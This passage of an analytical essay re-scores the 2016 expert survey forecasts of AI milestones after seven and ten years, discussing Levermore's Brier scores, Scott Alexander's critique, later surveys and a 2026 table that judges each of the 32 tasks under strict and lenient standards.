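Marcus agreed to a fixed list and outside judges, which makes it harder for him to change his criteria later. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) had earlier challenged Musk to a similar bet over his predictions about AGI. The list changed between Marcus's earlier proposals and the 2024 bet, partly in Brundage's favour, because the two removed physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. But they explained the change and made it before the bet began. Marcus will lose if the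 panel finds in 2028 that AI can do eight of the tasks, though he could still argue that AGI needs a ninth.

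## Scoring the whole list after seven and ten years

A judge can also score each of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey and then assess the forecasts overall. Levermore (2023) did this in February 2023, nearly seven years after the survey, using the median answers of the fixed-probabilities group. Averaging over 32 tasks removes some of the luck in any single forecast, but it doesn't remove the effect of the judge's own standards, since one person decided every item.

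### The 2023 scoring

Levermore counted a task as feasible if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023. Because a task becomes feasible up to a year before a lab finishes it, he compared his verdicts with the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, rather than six and a half. He acknowledged that counting only public successes probably made his total too low.

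He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Drawing straight lines between the published 10%, 50% and 90% dates gives 9.2, so his estimate is sound.

He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a task that AI had done and 0 for one it hadn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers had given only three dates per task, so Levermore rounded down. A task whose 10% date had passed, but not its 50% date, counted as a 10% forecast. His published verdicts give this calculation:

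| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% (poker) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. One copy of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, still has an earlier score of 0.19. Levermore first counted StarCraft as met and explaining a program's moves in a game as unmet, then reversed both verdicts. StarCraft had a 50% forecast, so its squared error is 0.25 either way. The whole change came from the other task, which had a 10% forecast and whose squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81.

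Levermore then tested altered forecasts. He reported that if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures). If they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, they would have scored 0.29. When he randomly reassigned the dates among the tasks, the score was 0.31. He concluded that the researchers had judged the overall pace fairly well and had some idea of which areas would advance fastest.

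The evidence for the first conclusion is modest. Applying his rounding rule to the published dates gives 0.24 for the slower version and 0.25 for the faster one. The real forecasts still do best, but by a smaller margin than he reported.

The second conclusion is weaker. Someone who gave every task the same 29% chance would also have expected about nine successes, and would have scored 0.22 without knowing anything about the individual tasks. The shuffled score of 0.31 came from a single unlucky shuffle. The average over all shuffles of the rounded forecasts is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts.

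### What the poker verdict was worth

Poker was the only task the researchers had given a 90% chance by then. Levermore counted it as met, so it added just 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. If he had counted it as unmet, it would have added 0.81 and raised the average by 0.025, from 0.21 to 0.24.

That matters because the real forecasts beat the average shuffle by only about 0.055. If the poker milestone is counted as unmet, 48% of shuffles do at least as well as the real forecasts. Most of the evidence that the researchers could tell easy tasks from hard ones therefore depends on accepting Pluribus's results as enough to meet the poker milestone, even though the milestone is about a tournament that Pluribus never entered.

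Levermore counted the history essay as unmet, although ChatGPT had been out for three months. A British history teacher who marked a ChatGPT essay on the survey's whaling question gave it 5 out of 9, a good pass but not a high grade. Counting the essay as met would also have raised the score to 0.24, because the rounded forecast was 10%.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander counted 11 milestones as met. He agreed with Levermore on everything except the essay milestone, which he dated to 2023, the researchers' median forecast. All three judges he mentions accepted Pluribus as meeting the poker milestone. Alexander found that the researchers' forecasts were too early about as often as too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling".

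This balance is less impressive than it looks, because most of the forecast dates were still in the future. By 2023, a task with a median date of 2026 could have come early but not yet late. All six tasks that came early in Alexander's table had a median of 2026, while the late ones all had medians of 2022 or earlier. He also noted that the researchers had been wrong only once when they were 90% sure, about Angry Birds, but that was one of only three 90% dates that had passed by then. The other two were for poker and grouping pictures of new objects.

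### Forecasting things that had already happened

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. Grace and colleagues kept all 32 tasks "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved". Keeping the same tasks makes the three surveys comparable and tests whether researchers recognise a milestone that AI has already passed.

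In 2022, many did not. The table shows the median dates that Alexander's article gives for an even chance of each task being done, for four tasks he counted as done before the second survey began.

| Task | Done | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of new kinds of object | 2021 | mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Film a scene from a new angle | 2021 | 2026 | 2027 |
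| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |

The forecast made in 2022 put the poker milestone eight years after Pluribus. The poker date had also moved later by more than the date for any other task on the list.

Grace and colleagues plotted the 2023 poker forecast on a chart without printing the number, but their preprint compares the two years' answers from respondents who gave dates. The 2023 dates for poker were about one year earlier, with an interval from 1.4 years later to 3.5 years earlier. That puts the new forecast at roughly 2026 or 2027, still seven or eight years after Pluribus. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports about 250 estimates for each task, so the sample was no longer tiny.

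The respondents may not have known. The survey assigns tasks at random, so someone who works on medical images may have to forecast poker without having heard of Pluribus.

Another possible explanation is that respondents read the question more strictly. Nobody has shown that a program would be the favourite in the Main Event, so a future date is defensible on that reading. The wording was the same in 2016, when the median answer was three years, but Pluribus may have changed how people read it. A researcher who knew about Pluribus and saw poker on a list of future achievements could reasonably have assumed that the question meant something harder.

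Alexander tested this with five more milestones that, by his judges' count, ChatGPT met when it came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed. AI hadn't yet done these tasks when the researchers answered, so the questions weren't confusing in the same way. The median forecasts were four, five, five, nine and ten years. Respondents were about as wrong on these tasks as on the ones already done, so a stricter reading of poker can't be the main explanation.

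In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates (about 7%) gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible if a milestone stays feasible once it becomes feasible. Grace and colleagues removed these answers. Such obvious carelessness is too rare to explain a median that is years off, although less visible carelessness may have been more common.

Alexander's explanation fits the pattern best. He suggests that people turn a feeling about difficulty into a conventional number of years, so "hard but not impossible" might become six years, whichever year someone asks. In that case, predicted dates should become six years later between surveys held six years apart, whereas they shouldn't move at all if respondents had fixed dates in mind. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. Alexander's explanation would also explain why similar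 habits produced good forecasts in 2016 and bad ones in 2022, when many of the tasks were only months away.

The comparison in the final paper supports the same conclusion. For 18 of the tasks from the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates had moved earlier for three and later for 15 during a period of rapid progress.

### What critics concluded about expert forecasts

Levermore thought his results should move a sceptic slightly towards the researchers' longer-term dates. Alexander was much more critical after seeing the 2022 answers. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to do the tasks and the actual order. But he still argued against ignoring the forecasts, saying that a weak guide is better than none and that people who reject every forecast tend to substitute their own preferred date.

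Practised forecasters do better, though AI seems to be hard for them too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on the AI questions. Alexander describes the improvement on AI questions as about half the overall improvement, but it is 70%. The AI questions may also have been harder than the rest.

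Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents' answers varied widely and that small changes in wording changed the results a lot. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. That seems right for questions about how a technique works, but the poker answers show that it isn't true for every part of the field.

### The list in December 2026

The survey's ten-year mark passed in June 2026, so its fixed-years forecasts can now be scored too. The median forecasts for ten years add up to 12.9 of the 32 tasks.

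The table uses two standards. A strict judge asks whether an AI system has publicly done what the milestone's wording describes, or something plainly harder. A lenient judge asks the survey's own question, whether one of the best-resourced labs could very probably do the task within a year. A milestone is "met" if both judges would say yes, "disputed" if only the lenient judge would, and "unmet" if neither would.

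| Task | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | Met | Current models reach this fairly low standard in the major languages |
| Group images of new kinds of object | Met | Image models could do this by 2021 |
| Film a scene from a new angle | Met | Software could rebuild scenes in 3D by 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | Met | The standard is a typical person, not a professional |
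| Match the best Putnam entrants | Met | AI has solved much harder research problems |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | Met | A robot ran faster than record pace for 21.1 km |
| Learn to sort very long lists | Met | AI now discovers harder algorithms by itself |
| Write simple Python programs | Met | Models do this routinely |
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | Met | Models can search the web and read faster than experts |
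| Answer open-ended factual questions | Met | Models can also explain what they find |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | Met | Models can set out evidence on several sides |
| Write a high-school history essay | Met | Models now write well above this level |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | Met | The explanation only has to feel complete to a layman |
| Translate a new language from one bilingual text | Disputed | The closest test supplied more material |
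| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | Disputed | No public system has learned from films alone |
| Handle telephone banking | Disputed | No public comparison covers unusual requests and annoyance |
| Recognise an object seen once | Disputed | The object may already be in the training data |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | Disputed | Tests mostly use short clips and ordinary listeners |
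| Prove and propose publishable theorems | Disputed | AI proves them, but people mostly choose the questions |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | Disputed | No public win from video alone |
| Learn any computer game in ten minutes | Disputed | The best evidence comes from turn-based puzzles |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | Disputed | No large lab seems to have tried |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Disputed | The usual benchmark has only 57 games |
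| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | Disputed | The best-known results needed two hours |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | Disputed | An AI song topped a Korean chart, but none has reached this one |
| Imitate a new Taylor Swift song | Disputed | No public test with experienced listeners |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Disputed | Good enough to have a chance, but not proven the best |
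| Work out the laws of a virtual world | Disputed | A model may just recall the physics it has read |
| Beat the best Go players with human practice | Unmet | The leading programs play far more games |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Unmet | Robots have been too slow |
| Build any LEGO set | Unmet | No general-purpose robot seems close to *any* set |
| Write a bestselling novel | Unmet | Nobody has tested whole books on readers |

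A strict judge would count 13 milestones as met, and a lenient one would count 28. Another judge could reasonably score three or four of the items differently.

The two Atari verdicts are more generous than those of Levermore and Alexander, who both counted the tasks as unmet. In 2020 DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the standard human scores, which came largely from professional testers, on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. A strict judge can object that Atari consoles had hundreds of games. For the 20-minute task, the program EfficientZero beat the human score on at least half of 26 games in 2021, after two hours of play on each. That is six times the time allowed, but the milestone requires beating only novices.

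The question of what counts as help also affects several language tasks. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person given the same materials. Those materials included a grammar book and a word list, whereas the milestone allows only one bilingual text and requires the model to match a team of experts.

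For sorting and Python, a sceptic could say in 2023 that language models had read thousands of sorting programs and so were hardly working from a specification and a few examples. That objection is much weaker now that AI systems have found new algorithms for problems people had failed to solve.

Laundry is the most surprising failure, since the researchers gave it a 90% chance within ten years. Several companies showed robots folding mixed piles of clothes in 2024 and 2025, but more slowly than a practised person. The milestone requires matching the median shop employee on both quality and speed, so a robot that folds perfectly at a third of the speed fails, even though many households would want it. Robots are improving quickly, so this verdict may soon change. LEGO is harder because the milestone covers "any" set, and large sets have thousands of small pieces that a robot has to find,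 turn and press together without breaking what it has already built.

Angry Birds shows that a "disputed" verdict may have little to do with the state of the technology. No AI has yet had a well-known victory over the best players, but AI agents can now operate software by looking at the screen, and the game gives a clear score after every attempt. A large lab could almost certainly build a winning program within a year, but it has little reason to do so.

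### Which way the errors lean

The next table groups the tasks by how soon the fixed-probabilities group expected them. The expected numbers come from linear interpolation between the published dates, with each task's probability capped at 90%.

| Forecast in 2016 | Tasks | Expected after ten years | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance within ten years | 9 | 8.1 | 3 | 8 |
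| Even chance in 7 to 8.5 years | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Even chance in exactly ten years | 15 | 7.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Even chance in 20 years or more | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 32 | 18.4 | 13 | 28 |

Under strict judging, the researchers were much too confident about the tasks they thought were close, but almost exactly right about the 15 tasks with a median of ten years. Under lenient judging, they were right about the close tasks and too cautious about nearly everything else. Even if only half of the disputed items count, the total is 20 or 21, which is more than either group of respondents expected. The lenient standard is closer to the original question because the survey asked about feasibility, and by that standard the researchers tended to expect progress too late.

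The individual forecasts score poorly under either standard. With Levermore's rounding rule, the ten-year Brier score is 0.33 on strict judging and 0.25 on lenient judging. Someone who had said 50% for every task would have scored 0.25. The score was a respectable 0.21 in 2023, but it got worse, partly because eight more forecasts had reached 90% by 2026, and the Brier score penalizes mistakes at 90% heavily.

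The errors also differ by subject. Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. The public record still looks much the same, and mathematics is now far ahead of its forecasts. AI has met all five tasks that involve answering questions, writing an essay or writing Python, while the researchers expected it to meet about three. A strict judge would count none of the seven game-playing tasks as met, although the researchers expected about five.

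The games result probably reflects what labs chose to work on more than what AI can do. A lenient judge would count six of the seven, all except Go. DeepMind moved on from StarCraft after reaching Grandmaster level, and nobody with comparable resources seems to have worked on the remaining games on the list. In 2016 games were a central test of AI research, so respondents may have expected labs to keep working on them, even though the instructions were to ignore what labs would choose to do.

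Which version of the question produced better forecasts depends on how strictly the milestones are judged. The fixed-years group expected 12.9 successes, almost exactly the strict count of 13. The fixed-probabilities group expected about 18, which is closer to the lenient count of 28 than the other group's forecast but still well short of it.
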